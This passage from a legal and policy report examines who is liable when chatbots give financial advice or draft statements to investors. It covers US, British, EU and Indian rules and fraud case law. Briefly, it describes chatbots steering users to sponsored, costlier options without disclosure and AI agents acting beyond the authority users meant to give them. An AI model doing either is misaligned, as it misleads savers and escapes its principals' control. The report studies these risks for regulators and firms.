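In an earlier study, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), only three participants clicked on a link disclosing the advertising. Many more asked the chatbot about the advertisements or told it to remove them. If a chatbot answered such a question by denying that the advertising was paid for, that would be a false statement about the commercial interests behind its answers, which is much easier to prosecute than an unfair comparison.

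Users can also protect themselves by asking for a comparison table. In an earlier experiment, most of 23 models followed a gentle instruction to recommend a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. *Just Ask for a Table* built on that experiment and found that a short request for a table defeated such recommendations in twelve models, perhaps because a table gives every option the same space. This only helps people who think to ask, and in Salvi's experiment fewer than a quarter of those who used the openly persuasive but unlabelled chatbot noticed any bias.

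## What rules govern AI-generated financial advice?

Under consumer and advertising law, a company can be liable when a chatbot's answer misleads someone. Under financial regulation, a company also generally needs a licence to recommend investments to clients, so a chatbot's recommendation can be illegal even if it is accurate.

### How one question turns into advice

Suppose a saver in London tells a chatbot that she has £25,000 in the bank and asks what to do with it. If the chatbot explains that she can pay up to £20,000 a year into an ISA, a British account whose returns are tax-free, it is giving information, which anyone may do. If it then praises one firm's ISA and links to the application form, it is marketing an investment. If it also asks about her age, debts and plans and tells her that someone in her position should put £20,000 into a particular share fund, it is giving personal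 advice.

The saver may not notice these changes, because the chatbot's tone stays the same. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), which the board of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) commissioned, finds that the line between guidance and advice works well for separate conversations with people but becomes harder to maintain when a model keeps tailoring its suggestions to one user.

Under EU law, a company gives investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation about a transaction. A recommendation is personal if the company either considered the client's circumstances or presented the investment as suitable for her. A company can therefore give investment advice by accident if its chatbot tells a client "this fund is right for you," even if the chatbot hasn't asked her any questions.

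### American brokerage firms

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees US brokerage firms under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its Rule 2210 requires firms' communications with the public to be fair and balanced, and bans false, exaggerated or misleading claims. A text that reaches more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a "retail communication", which a qualified supervisor must usually approve before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm must supervise but need not approve in advance.

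FINRA explained in 2024 that a chatbot's messages can be correspondence or retail communications, depending on their nature and how many people receive them, and that the firm is responsible for them whether a person or AI wrote them. A reply to one saver looks like correspondence, but if the chatbot gives 26 customers the same answer within a month, the firm has arguably issued a retail communication that no supervisor approved. It is unclear how similar the answers would have to be. A cautious firm could have its chatbot answer common questions with approved text, though it would then lose much of the benefit of a language model.

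In June 2024, FINRA reminded firms in Regulatory Notice 24-09 that the existing rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, including one bought from a supplier. The notice created no new duties. FINRA told firms that use generative AI for supervision to cover the model's reliability and accuracy in their procedures.

FINRA went further in December 2025, when its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) included a separate section on generative AI for the first time. The report repeats that the rules are "intended to be technologically neutral", as quoted in Greenberg Traurig's *Providing Useful Tools FINRA Releases Its 2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). DLA Piper's *FINRA flags generative AI risks and governance expectations* (2025) explains that firms must adapt their written supervisory procedures to the technology they use. FINRA's report also suggests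 recording which model version the firm used and when, having people regularly check outputs for errors and bias, and keeping logs of prompts and outputs, which might be the saver's only proof of what the chatbot told her.

The report also warns that AI agents may act without human approval or beyond the authority a user meant to give them. FINRA's priorities for 2027 again include AI agents, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026).

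When a broker's chatbot recommends a fund or other security to a retail customer, the broker must also act in that customer's best interest under the SEC's Regulation Best Interest, which has applied since 2020. In 2001 guidance on online trading, FINRA's predecessor said that whether a communication is a recommendation does not depend on whether a person or a computer program initiated it, and that a message is more likely to count as one the more closely the firm tailors it to the customer. The guidance was written for much simpler software, but its reasoning does not depend on the software being simple.

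### American investment advisers

Investment advisers, who charge for advice and do not usually execute trades themselves, owe their clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Under the SEC's 2019 interpretation, an adviser must understand the client's goals, give advice in the client's best interest, and disclose conflicts of interest fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

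The SEC can enforce part of the Act by proving negligence. If an adviser's chatbot invented a low fee for a fund and recommended the fund on that basis, the adviser could breach its duty by having failed to test the chatbot. The duty also covers bad advice that contains no false statement. For example, a chatbot that describes a fund accurately may still serve a saver badly if it recommends the fund without asking whether she has expensive credit card debt.

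SEC staff made a similar point in 2017 about robo-advisers, programs that choose a portfolio from a client's answers to a questionnaire. The staff advised firms to consider whether the questions gather enough information and whether the program deals with inconsistent answers. A language model can ask better follow-up questions than a fixed questionnaire, but the firm cannot know in advance which ones the model will ask.

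A separate SEC rule covers advisers' marketing. It forbids untrue statements of material fact and requires an adviser to have a reasonable basis for believing that it can prove its factual claims if the SEC asks. The FTC imposes a similar substantiation duty on advertisers. Most one-to-one messages fall outside the marketing rule, but the SEC explained when it adopted the rule in 2020 that algorithm-based messages nominally addressed to one person still count if the adviser distributes them widely. A chatbot that gives thousands of prospective clients the same sales pitch would probably fall under the rule. Its answers to individual clients remain subject to the Advisers Act's general ban on fraud.

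In 2023, the SEC proposed requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that guides investors, rather than only disclose them. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2025. An adviser whose model favours the adviser's own funds must still disclose the conflict, but no special rule requires it to remove the preference from the model.

In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client can cancel an unlawful advisory contract and recover the fees under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, but cannot sue under the Act for investment losses. To recover those losses, the client would need a claim under state law.

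### British promotions, advice and support

British law forbids a business to communicate an invitation or inducement to invest unless the FCA has authorised the business or an authorised firm has approved the content. Breaking this rule is a crime, and the investor can usually recover money paid under a resulting agreement. An unauthorised company could get approval for a fixed advertisement, but it could hardly get approval for answers its chatbot has not yet generated. Authorised firms don't need that approval, but their promotions must be clear, fair and not misleading.

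Authorised firms must also follow the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, which requires them to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, avoid causing foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Suppose a bank's chatbot wrongly tells the saver that she can pay all £25,000 into her ISA this year. The bank knows the limit and can foresee that some customers will ask about it and rely on the answer. The Duty requires the bank to monitor results and put problems right, but not to guarantee every sentence.

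The saver cannot sue the bank for breaching the Consumer Duty itself, but she can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is free for consumers and can order compensation. This makes it considerably safer for her to rely on a regulated firm's chatbot than on a general assistant, even if both give the same answer.

Only about 9% of British consumers pay for traditional regulated advice, according to Mills. To help the rest, Britain introduced "targeted support" in April 2026. Authorised firms with a specific permission may now suggest pensions or investments designed for a group of consumers with common characteristics. For example, a firm might suggest a diversified fund to people who hold much more cash than they need for emergencies.

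The rules set limits that a chatbot could easily break. According to CMS's *Targeted support*, firms may not define groups in so much detail that the result resembles comprehensive individual advice. They must also drop a suggestion if they know, or ought to know, that it may not suit the customer, for example because of something she has mentioned. If a saver says she needs the money for a house deposit next spring, the chatbot must drop the suggestion of a share fund. A web form would not capture that detail, but a chatbot invites people to mention such things. A firm that uses one therefore needs it to recognise information that rules a suggestion out, without using other personal details to tailor the suggestion.

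On 2 December 2026 the FCA published final rules on "limited scope advice", a personal recommendation on a single decision that doesn't require a full review of the client's finances. Wraight (2026), in *FCA finalises rules letting firms give narrower advice on single money decisions*, reports that the rules take effect on 2 June 2027 and that nineteen firms already have permission to offer targeted support. The ombudsman will generally not regard limited scope advice as unfair if the firm explained its limits clearly and followed the FCA's rules. The new rules are not specific to AI, but limited scope advice is closer than targeted support to what an investment firm might want its chatbot to do for the saver. The firm would still have to collect the information relevant to her decision and make sure the advice is suitable.

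### The EU and India

Under a 2017 EU regulation, a firm that gives investment advice wholly or partly through an automated system remains fully responsible for assessing whether the investment suits the client.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) applied the same principle to newer models in a statement of 30 May 2024 on AI in retail investment services. It told firms that their management bodies are responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them. ESMA asked firms to check the information they feed into AI systems and to test the results, so that clients do not receive false information or misleading advice. The statement also covers staff who use public chatbots, with or without their managers' approval, so the rules still apply when an adviser pastes ChatGPT's summary of a fund into an email.

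In March 2025 ESMA warned people who use AI tools to invest that financial regulators do not authorise or supervise public AI tools, and that the providers have no obligation to act in an investor's best interest. The EU's AI Act adds little here, since its list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not investment advice. ESMA appears not to have proposed binding rules on AI-generated advice since its 2024 statement.

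Since February 2025, Indian regulations have made any company regulated by the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) solely responsible for the AI output it relies on or deals with, whether it built or bought the tool and however little it uses it. A company therefore could not defend itself to SEBI by blaming the tool's supplier, although it could still try to recover its losses from the supplier under their contract. Investment advisers must also tell clients how far they use AI. In June 2025, SEBI proposed more detailed guidelines on testing and governance, with lighter requirements for tools that firms use only internally.

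SEBI's rule applies only to companies it already regulates. If an Indian saver asks a general assistant instead of her broker's chatbot, the question is again whether the assistant's developer needs a licence.

### Does a general assistant need a licence?

In the United States, the main authority is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked Christopher Lowe's registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offences, but he kept publishing investment newsletters. The Supreme Court allowed this because the Investment Advisers Act excludes publishers of genuine financial publications "of general and regular circulation". Lowe's newsletters contained his own commentary, not disguised promotion of somebody else's shares, and he offered them to the public on a regular schedule without tailoring them to any subscriber's portfolio. The Court assumed that his communications with readers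 would stay "entirely impersonal".

A general assistant fits this description when it explains what an index fund is. It fits much less well when it recommends a fund to the saver, because the conversation is private, she chooses when it happens, and the answer is about her portfolio. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal trial judge refused to dismiss a case against an online stock picker known as Tokyo Joe, who published recommendations but also communicated with subscribers by email and in chat rooms. A developer's position would be weaker still if a fund provider paid it, because its assistant's commentary would no longer be disinterested.

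A developer that loses the publisher exclusion is not automatically an adviser, because the Act covers only people in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. The developer can argue that it sells a general tool, that its subscription price is unrelated to investing, and that the user steered the conversation. But the SEC's staff have long held that someone who regularly gives advice about specific securities is in the business, even if the advice is a sideline, and they interpret compensation broadly. No US court appears to have decided whether the developer of a general assistant is an adviser, and free-speech arguments would complicate any attempt to require a licence.

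The FCA has been more explicit, stating in its March 2026 report on the limits of its powers that people who use general-purpose models such as ChatGPT or Claude "aren't receiving regulated advice". They also aren't protected by the ombudsman or by the compensation scheme that covers customers of failed firms. A company that deploys a model specifically to give financial advice probably does need authorisation.

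Fatchett, in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, disputes this after asking several widely available models for financial advice. The wording of British law gives him some support. Only a personal recommendation counts as regulated advice for most authorised firms, but a wider definition still applies to companies without authorisation. It covers advice on the merits of buying or selling a particular investment, even if the advice isn't personal. An assistant's statement that a named fund is a good buy seems to meet this definition. The developer's best reply is that it does not carry on a business of advising on investments. It could also point to an exclusion for newspapers and information services whose main purpose is not investment advice, similar to the American exclusion for publishers.

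The FCA's distinction depends on what the developer set the tool up to do, even though the risk to a saver depends on what the tool tells her. Mills warns that unregulated assistants can give personalised recommendations, which authorised firms say they are not allowed to provide without giving full advice. Mills also said that a chatbot's continuous and adaptive recommendations may start to look like regulated advice (Insurance Journal, 2026). Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* explains that Mills recommended that the FCA review the use of general assistants for financial decisions within three to six months of July 2026.

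The FCA's most recent guidance, published on 24 November 2026, concerns AI agents that can move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a company may need a licence even if it describes itself as a technology provider, and that the FCA acknowledged the difficulty of models that use personal context. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that an app that at first only presents information may need authorisation as its developer adds functions. The guidance does not change the March position on ordinary conversations, but a developer that keeps giving its assistant new powers cannot rely on that position permanently.

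Many users don't know about the distinction. In an April 2026 survey of 5,026 consumers commissioned by the FCA, only 40% correctly answered that someone who had received investment advice from a general-purpose assistant had no formal route for recourse, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). In a July survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, according to the FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities*. The FCA has asked AI providers to state the limits of their financial answers in clear and consistent disclaimers, but as of October it had set no deadline.

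### How often assistants get money questions wrong

In November 2025, the British consumer organisation Which? published a test that resembled the saver's situation. It asked six AI tools 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights, and its experts scored the answers. The scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity, with ChatGPT at 64%. They reflected qualities such as clarity and usefulness as well as accuracy, so they are not error rates, and they do not show how the tools did on money questions alone.

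ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot told users that they could invest £25,000 in an ISA, although the limit is £20,000, according to PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice*. The question had deliberately included the wrong limit, and neither tool corrected it, just as the Aesthetify chatbot had accepted the title that a user suggested. People who need help with ISAs are the most likely to get the limit wrong when they ask.

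Other tests set harder tasks and report error rates. In the FinanceBench test of November 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo with a document search tool answered incorrectly or refused on 81% of 150 questions about company filings. On a 2025 benchmark of 537 financial research questions, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 46.8% right. In July 2025, no model tested on TaxCalcBench calculated even a third of its 51 simplified US tax returns correctly. These models are all at least a year old, and current ones are far more capable. The figures therefore show how unreliable assistants were when people were already using them for such questions, and can't be used as error rates for 2026.

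These tests also measure whether an answer is correct, which is only part of what makes advice good. Whether a particular saver should buy shares, for example, has no agreed answer to test against. In 2025 the FCA compared guidance on cash savings from language models with an ordinary FAQ page. According to Financial Institutions News (2025), it concluded that the models' effectiveness depends on context and that companies need human judgement as well as automated checks to validate the output. A firm defending its chatbot under the Consumer Duty would need evidence of this kind about its own customers, because a published benchmark score is weak evidence about them.

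Some people rely on AI answers even though they know the answers can be wrong. In the FCA's July survey, 73% of respondents knew that AI can provide inaccurate information, but 38% thought it was fine to base an investment decision solely on its output.

### Enforcement so far

No financial regulator appears to have punished a company for investment advice that a generative model wrote. The closest American cases concern what people said about automated services. In 2018 the SEC fined the robo-adviser Wealthfront $250,000, partly because it told clients it would monitor their accounts for trades that could undo a tax benefit but failed to do so. In 2022 Charles Schwab agreed to pay $187 million after the SEC found that its robo-adviser kept a share of clients' money in cash in a way that earned income for the company, while Schwab claimed that it set the share by a disciplined investment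 method. A company can therefore be penalized for falsely explaining how a program chooses investments, even if the program itself makes no statement.

In March 2024 the SEC fined two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for false claims about their use of AI. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". These were AI washing cases, like the FTC's action against DoNotPay, and did not depend on what any model had told a client. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) therefore advises brokers to keep descriptions of their AI accurate and balanced.

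FINRA has already held a broker responsible for statements written by others. In March 2024 it fined M1 Finance $850,000 over social media posts by influencers the company had paid to recruit customers. Some of the posts were not fair or balanced, and no supervisor at M1 had approved them. A broker has more control over its own chatbot than over hundreds of influencers, so it would struggle to argue that FINRA should treat the chatbot more leniently.

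The absence of cases may mainly reflect how firms use the technology. FINRA found that its member firms most commonly used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. British firms have mostly kept people involved, according to Mills, so an employee can still catch a mistake before a client sees it. General AI assistants answer savers directly, but regulators have so far mostly responded to them with warnings. According to Albu, the FCA says it can intervene when a company offers regulated services without authorisation, and will do so if necessary.

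## Who is responsible when AI writes a statement to investors?

A broker's duties come from its relationship with a client. A listed company usually has no such relationship with the people who trade its shares, but it must not mislead them. Suppose the coat shop has grown into a chain whose shares trade on a US stock exchange. Its finance team asks a language model to draft the quarterly report, and the draft gives revenue as $48 million when it was $40 million. The chief financial officer skims and approves the draft, and the share price rises when the chain publishes the report.

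### How much of company reporting AI writes

ON Semiconductor and Hewlett Packard Enterprise already use AI to write first drafts of their quarterly and annual filings, which executives then edit, according to *AI Is Reshaping Financial Reporting and How Company Leadership is Catching Up* (Slack-Jorgensen, 2025). In a 2025 survey by the National Investor Relations Institute, nearly 60% of investor-relations staff used AI in their work, as CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention* reports.

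Estimates of how much published text comes from AI vary by document type. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases came from language models by late 2024. CommPRO puts the figure at up to 4.5% of new content in 2024 across several kinds of disclosure. An informal analysis by Denain, cited in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), found signs of AI text in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls but few in SEC filings. Lawyers and auditors probably rewrite filings more heavily than press releases.

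A study of more than 5 million sentences about business risks in US filings seems to contradict Denain. One of the researchers explains in Esade's *When AI writes risk* that AI-generated sentences rose 38% after OpenAI released ChatGPT. But detection software also flags some sentences that people wrote, so a 38% rise from a small base may amount to few sentences. Risk sections with more AI text were shorter and easier to read, but more repetitive and less specific to the company. Share prices reacted less to them, which suggests that investors learned less.

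These studies measured whether a person or AI wrote the text, not whether it was true. No public case appears to trace a false figure in a securities filing to a language model. That may be because accountants catch such errors, but companies that correct a wrong number also have little reason to reveal which software produced it. Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026) confirms that the SEC has adopted no disclosure rules specific to AI, so the general rules against misleading investors apply.

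### What a fraud claim requires

The main rule against defrauding investors is Rule 10b-5, which the SEC issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids fraudulent schemes and untrue statements of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. The SEC can enforce it, and courts also let investors sue under it, although Congress never expressly gave them that right.

The Ninth Circuit's *Hable v. Godenzi* (2024) lists six things an investor must show: a material misrepresentation or omission, scienter (a guilty state of mind), a connection with a purchase or sale, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the falsehood and the loss. Four of these would be fairly easy to show in the chain's case. Revenue inflated by a fifth is material. Almost any public statement by a listed company can count as connected with trading, according to DLA Piper (2026). Someone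 who bought at the inflated price loses money when the truth comes out and the price falls, though the chain does not have to pay for a fall with an unrelated cause, such as a warehouse fire.

The investor doesn't need to have read the report, either. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume reliance if shares trade on an efficient market, because the price reflects what the company has told the public. The remaining questions are who made the statement, which is part of proving a misrepresentation, and whether anyone had scienter.

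### The maker of an approved report

In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued over mutual fund prospectuses that suggested the funds would curb market timing, a trading strategy that exploits delays in how funds value their shares. The funds' management company had helped write the prospectuses, but the funds belonged to a separate legal entity. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that the maker of a statement is the person or entity with "ultimate authority" over its content and over whether and how to communicate it.

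The majority compared the management company to a speechwriter. Crowell & Moring's *Supreme Court Limits the Meaning of "Making" a Statement Under Rule 10b-5* (2011) quotes the majority's explanation that the speaker "takes credit—or blame—for what is ultimately said". A model that drafts a quarterly report is in the speechwriter's position, and so is the developer that supplied it. The chain made the statement about its revenue, and so did the chief financial officer if she signed the report.

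The four dissenting justices objected that managers could now commit fraud through an "unknowing intermediary". AI drafting could give managers a new way to do this. A sales director who wants the share price to rise could feed false figures to the model, expecting the chief financial officer to trust the draft. The officer would then make the statement without knowing it was false, and the director, who knew, would not have made it.

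*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) partly closes this gap. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets, knowing they were worth less than $400,000 (Dorsey, 2019). His boss had supplied the content, so Lorenzo was not its maker. The Supreme Court still held him liable under the parts of Rule 10b-5 that forbid fraudulent schemes, because he had knowingly spread a falsehood. An employee of the chain who notices the wrong revenue figure and sends the report to investors anyway would face the same liability.

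*Lorenzo* applies less clearly to a person who only helps prepare a false statement, as the sales director did. The Congressional Research Service's *Lies and Schemes* (2019) notes that the Court left unclear how far scheme liability extends beyond dissemination. Unlike investors, the SEC can also pursue people who substantially assist a fraud, but it must show that someone else committed one.

### Investor chatbots and executive avatars

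Suppose a shareholder asks the chain's investor-relations chatbot about last quarter's revenue, and it answers $48 million although the published report correctly states $40 million. Nobody approved that answer. A defence lawyer could read *Janus* literally and argue that the statement had no maker because nobody had authority over its content.

That reading confuses having authority over a statement with exercising it. The chain could have limited the chatbot to approved text or switched it off. Unlike in *Janus*, where the funds stood between the defendant and investors, no independent company stood between the chain and the shareholder. Cooley points out that the Court also treated attribution to a party as strong evidence that only that party made the statement. Here, the chatbot's answers are attributed to the chain because it bears the chain's name and answers on its website. No US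 court appears to have decided the point, but the chain is by far the most likely maker of the statement. Its chief executive, who never saw the answer, is not a maker merely because she runs the company.

Responsibility is harder to assign when an AI avatar speaks as a particular person. In May 2025, avatars of the chief executives of Klarna, a payments company, and Zoom, a video-call software company, presented quarterly results. An avatar that reads an approved script is no different in law from a recorded video. If an avatar answered analysts' questions live, investors would attribute each answer to an executive who had chosen none of the words. A court would have to decide whether lending the avatar a face and voice counts as having authority over what it says.

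### Whose state of mind counts

The Supreme Court defined scienter in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976) as intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. When the false statement is an AI hallucination, recklessness is a more likely ground for liability than intent, as with deceit in English law. California Corporate & Securities Law's *Can AI Act With Scienter?* suggests that the question may be whether people were reckless to use AI for drafting.

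Investors who sue a company usually have to show that someone inside it had a guilty state of mind (scienter), and courts disagree about whose state of mind counts. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), the Fifth Circuit looked to the individuals who made or approved the statement, or supplied information or language for it. Exxon Mobil and three former officers were recently tried for securities fraud in a federal court in Texas, which is in that circuit. According to Goodwin (2026), the jury cleared them after being instructed that it could not find corporate scienter by combining what different officers and employees knew.

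This matters for AI drafts. The chain's accountant knows that revenue was $40 million, and the chief financial officer knows that the report states $48 million. Someone who combined their knowledge would conclude that the chain knew the published figure was false, but under the Exxon instruction, neither person's knowledge is enough to establish that.

The Seventh Circuit was more flexible in *Makor Issues & Rights v. Tellabs* (2008). It reasoned that if General Motors announced that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none, somebody senior enough to approve the announcement must have known it was false. An investor could make the same argument if the chain's report had put revenue at $400 million. The argument does not work for the chatbot's answer, however absurd, because no senior person approved it.

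Since 1995, investors have also had to set out facts that support a strong inference of scienter at the start of a case, usually before they can demand internal documents. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. The best evidence that a chatbot was unreliable is likely to be in the company's test records, which investors cannot see at that stage.

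Plaintiffs may also lack evidence of a motive. *More Than Human*, a study of earnings calls from 2015 to 2024, found that managers with stronger incentives to distort the market's view relied less on AI-generated language. AI text was more positive in tone, but it did not appear to help managers mislead. If that pattern holds, there will often be a believable innocent explanation for a random error in an AI draft.

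### When it is reckless to rely on the system

Many courts define recklessness as an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors, when the person knew of the danger or it was so obvious that they must have known. Even inexcusable negligence does not meet this definition. Gensler (2024), then chair of the SEC, distinguished harm that somebody programs a model to cause, predictable harm and truly unpredictable harm. When harm is predictable, one question is whether somebody recklessly disregarded the foreseeable risks of deploying a particular model.

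Recklessness means an extreme departure from ordinary care, so knowing that language models sometimes invent numbers is probably not enough to make a company reckless. Otherwise, every company that used one would be. An investor would have a much stronger case if the chain had launched its chatbot after tests showed that it misquoted revenue in one answer out of twenty. The same is true if the drafting tool had invented a figure the quarter before and the chief financial officer still did not check its next draft against the accounts.

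Human review is the obvious defence, but its quality varies. Chiu (2025), in *Using generative artificial intelligence in corporate narrative reporting*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and doubts that reviewers can always master all the information behind a report. She recommends training reviewers and giving them checklists of common errors. A company that does this has good evidence against recklessness even if a reviewer misses something, while the evidence is much weaker if the company knows its reviewers approve everything they receive.

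Outsiders may not catch the mistake either. Chiu adds that if investors and regulators analyse reports with the same model that helped write them, the model may treat its own error as fact. The false price could then last longer, and more people could buy at it.

The chain's legal position changes once someone responsible learns that the figure is wrong. According to DLA Piper, some courts have recognised a duty to correct a statement that was untrue when made. Leaving the figure uncorrected would be a person's decision, and an investor could then prove scienter from emails, as in other cases.

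### When people lie about AI

Scienter is easier to find when a founder misdescribes the technology. Such cases, known as AI washing, make up nearly all the SEC's enforcement over AI and statements to investors, and none depends on what a model wrote. In March 2024 the SEC fined Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia had said it used AI to predict "which companies and trends are about to make it big".

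In January 2025, the SEC settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a voice assistant for taking drive-through orders. Presto had told investors that the product eliminated human order-taking, but people had to help with most orders. The SEC imposed no fine. It relied partly on a provision that requires only negligence, so the case did not test scienter.

Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes two cases in which prosecutors also brought criminal charges. Kubient, an advertising technology company, told investors in its share offering that its AI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data to detect fraud, although it had analysed no actual data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Albert Saniger raised more than $40 million for Nate, a shopping app that he said completed purchases without human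 intervention. According to the government, the true automation rate was "effectively zero", and contractors in the Philippines placed the orders by hand. Saniger pleaded not guilty, and the criminal case was still at an early stage in mid-2026.

Other cases follow the same pattern. Jones Day (2024) mentions a settlement with Rockwell Capital Management, which had promised to predict prices with AI, and charges against a recruiting start-up's founder over claims about what its AI could do. Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* (2026) counts 23 AI-related SEC actions in federal court since 2000. Most concerned sham offerings, and few concerned the ordinary disclosures of established companies.

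Private class actions over AI rose from seven in 2023 to fifteen in 2024 and sixteen in 2025, according to figures cited by Quinn Emanuel. Secretariat's *Trends in AI-Related Securities Class Actions Through 2025* (2026) groups such suits into AI washing, undisclosed risks and algorithm failures. A New York judge let a suit proceed against GigaCloud, which had advertised "complex AI software" in its infrastructure. According to Alston & Bird (2025), the plaintiff alleged that GigaCloud relied instead on manual computations and 100 IT employees, and supported this with accounts from confidential witnesses. Former employees can testify that people did work attributed to AI, but they can seldom explain why a model wrote a particular sentence.

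In October 2026, the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was reviewing what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency is looking for companies that don't properly disclose their use of AI and people who use AI to deceive social media users. People in the second group do use generated text, but they intend to deceive.

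### Share offerings and signed reports

If the false revenue figure appears in a registration statement, the document a company files to sell securities to the public, investors do not have to prove anyone's state of mind. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the issuer liable for a material falsehood in that document, whether a model or an accountant invented it. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described this liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Established companies often incorporate their quarterly reports into registration statements by reference, so an error in a quarterly report can become part of the document used to sell shares.

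Suppose an investor buys 1,000 of the chain's new shares at $20 and sells them at $17 after the chain corrects the figure. She can claim $3,000, less any part of the fall that the chain proves had another cause. She must also show that her shares were issued under that registration statement. Since *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) confirmed this requirement, it has been a serious obstacle for people who buy on the open market, where new and old shares mix.

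Directors, underwriters and officers who sign the registration statement can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. Choudhuri's *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence* proposes a sliding scale that would impose strict liability when companies use autonomous AI without meaningful safeguards to prepare documents for a first share sale, and require scienter when AI only assists with periodic reports under substantial supervision. Issuers already face strict liability for documents of the first kind, so the proposal would mainly affect underwriters and experts, who could no longer rely on a reasonable investigation in such cases.

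Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify that they have reviewed each quarterly and annual report and that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. An officer who missed the invented figure has not necessarily certified falsely. But she also certifies that the company has controls designed to bring material information to her attention, and that is hard to defend if nobody compares AI drafts with the accounts.

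The SEC can also penalise the chain for filing a false quarterly report without proving scienter, because the duty to file accurate reports does not depend on intent. Stock exchange rules adopted in 2023 require listed companies to recover bonuses that executives received because of figures the company later restated, even if the executives were not at fault.

### One investor's question to a bot

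None of these rules on filings covers the chatbot's private answer, and a fraud claim over it would face problems beyond scienter. The answer was never public, so a court could not presume reliance. The shareholder would have to prove that the $48 million figure led her to buy, and she would have few other claimants to share the cost of a lawsuit.

Regulation FD, the SEC's 2000 rule on fair disclosure, bars a company from giving material non-public information only to market professionals, or to shareholders who are likely to trade on it. A company that does so intentionally must tell the public at the same time, while one that does so by accident must tell the public promptly, generally within 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure.

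An invented revenue figure is hardly information about the company, so Regulation FD probably doesn't apply to it. The rule would matter if the chatbot had access to internal accounts and revealed the true revenue of $40 million a week before the report came out. Making the chatbot available to everyone would not help, because each answer reaches only one person. The chain might not even learn of the leak unless someone reads the chat logs. The simplest precaution is to give an investor chatbot only documents the company has already published, though it could still disclose something by confirming, rightly or wrongly, that an old forecast still holds.

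Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a company is not liable to investors for a forecast or other forward-looking statement if meaningful cautionary language accompanies it. Even without that language, most courts protect the company unless investors prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement with actual knowledge that it was false.

If the chain's chatbot predicts, without an executive's approval, that revenue will double next year, investors cannot prove what the statute requires, and recklessness is not enough. Oddly, the chain would be safer from private lawsuits because nobody had looked at the prediction. But to claim this protection, it would have to accept that the prediction was its own or made on its behalf.

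The safe harbour has limits that matter more for a chatbot than for a prepared speech. It does not cover statements about past revenue, and a chatbot can easily put an invented figure for last quarter and a prediction for the next one in the same sentence. It does not apply to a company's initial public offering, and it does not bind the SEC.

### Market abuse in the EU and Britain

European rules depend less on the speaker's state of mind. The EU's Market Abuse Regulation forbids anyone to spread information that is likely to give false or misleading signals about a security if the person "knew, or ought to have known" that the information was false or misleading. A chain listed in Frankfurt that published the wrong revenue figure would struggle to argue that it had no reason to know the figure was wrong. National regulators must be able to fine companies at least €15 million or 15% of annual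 turnover for market manipulation. Listed companies must also publish inside information as soon as possible, and a leak to one investor triggers a duty similar to that in Regulation FD. A chatbot's false answer to one small shareholder is unlikely to move the price, so the ban on misleading signals would seldom apply to it.

Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU, but investors who seek compensation for false company reports face a test closer to the American one. The company is liable for an untrue statement only if a director or comparable senior manager knew it was untrue or was reckless about whether it was true. A company that uses a drafting tool carelessly might therefore face a fine from the FCA but owe investors no damages.

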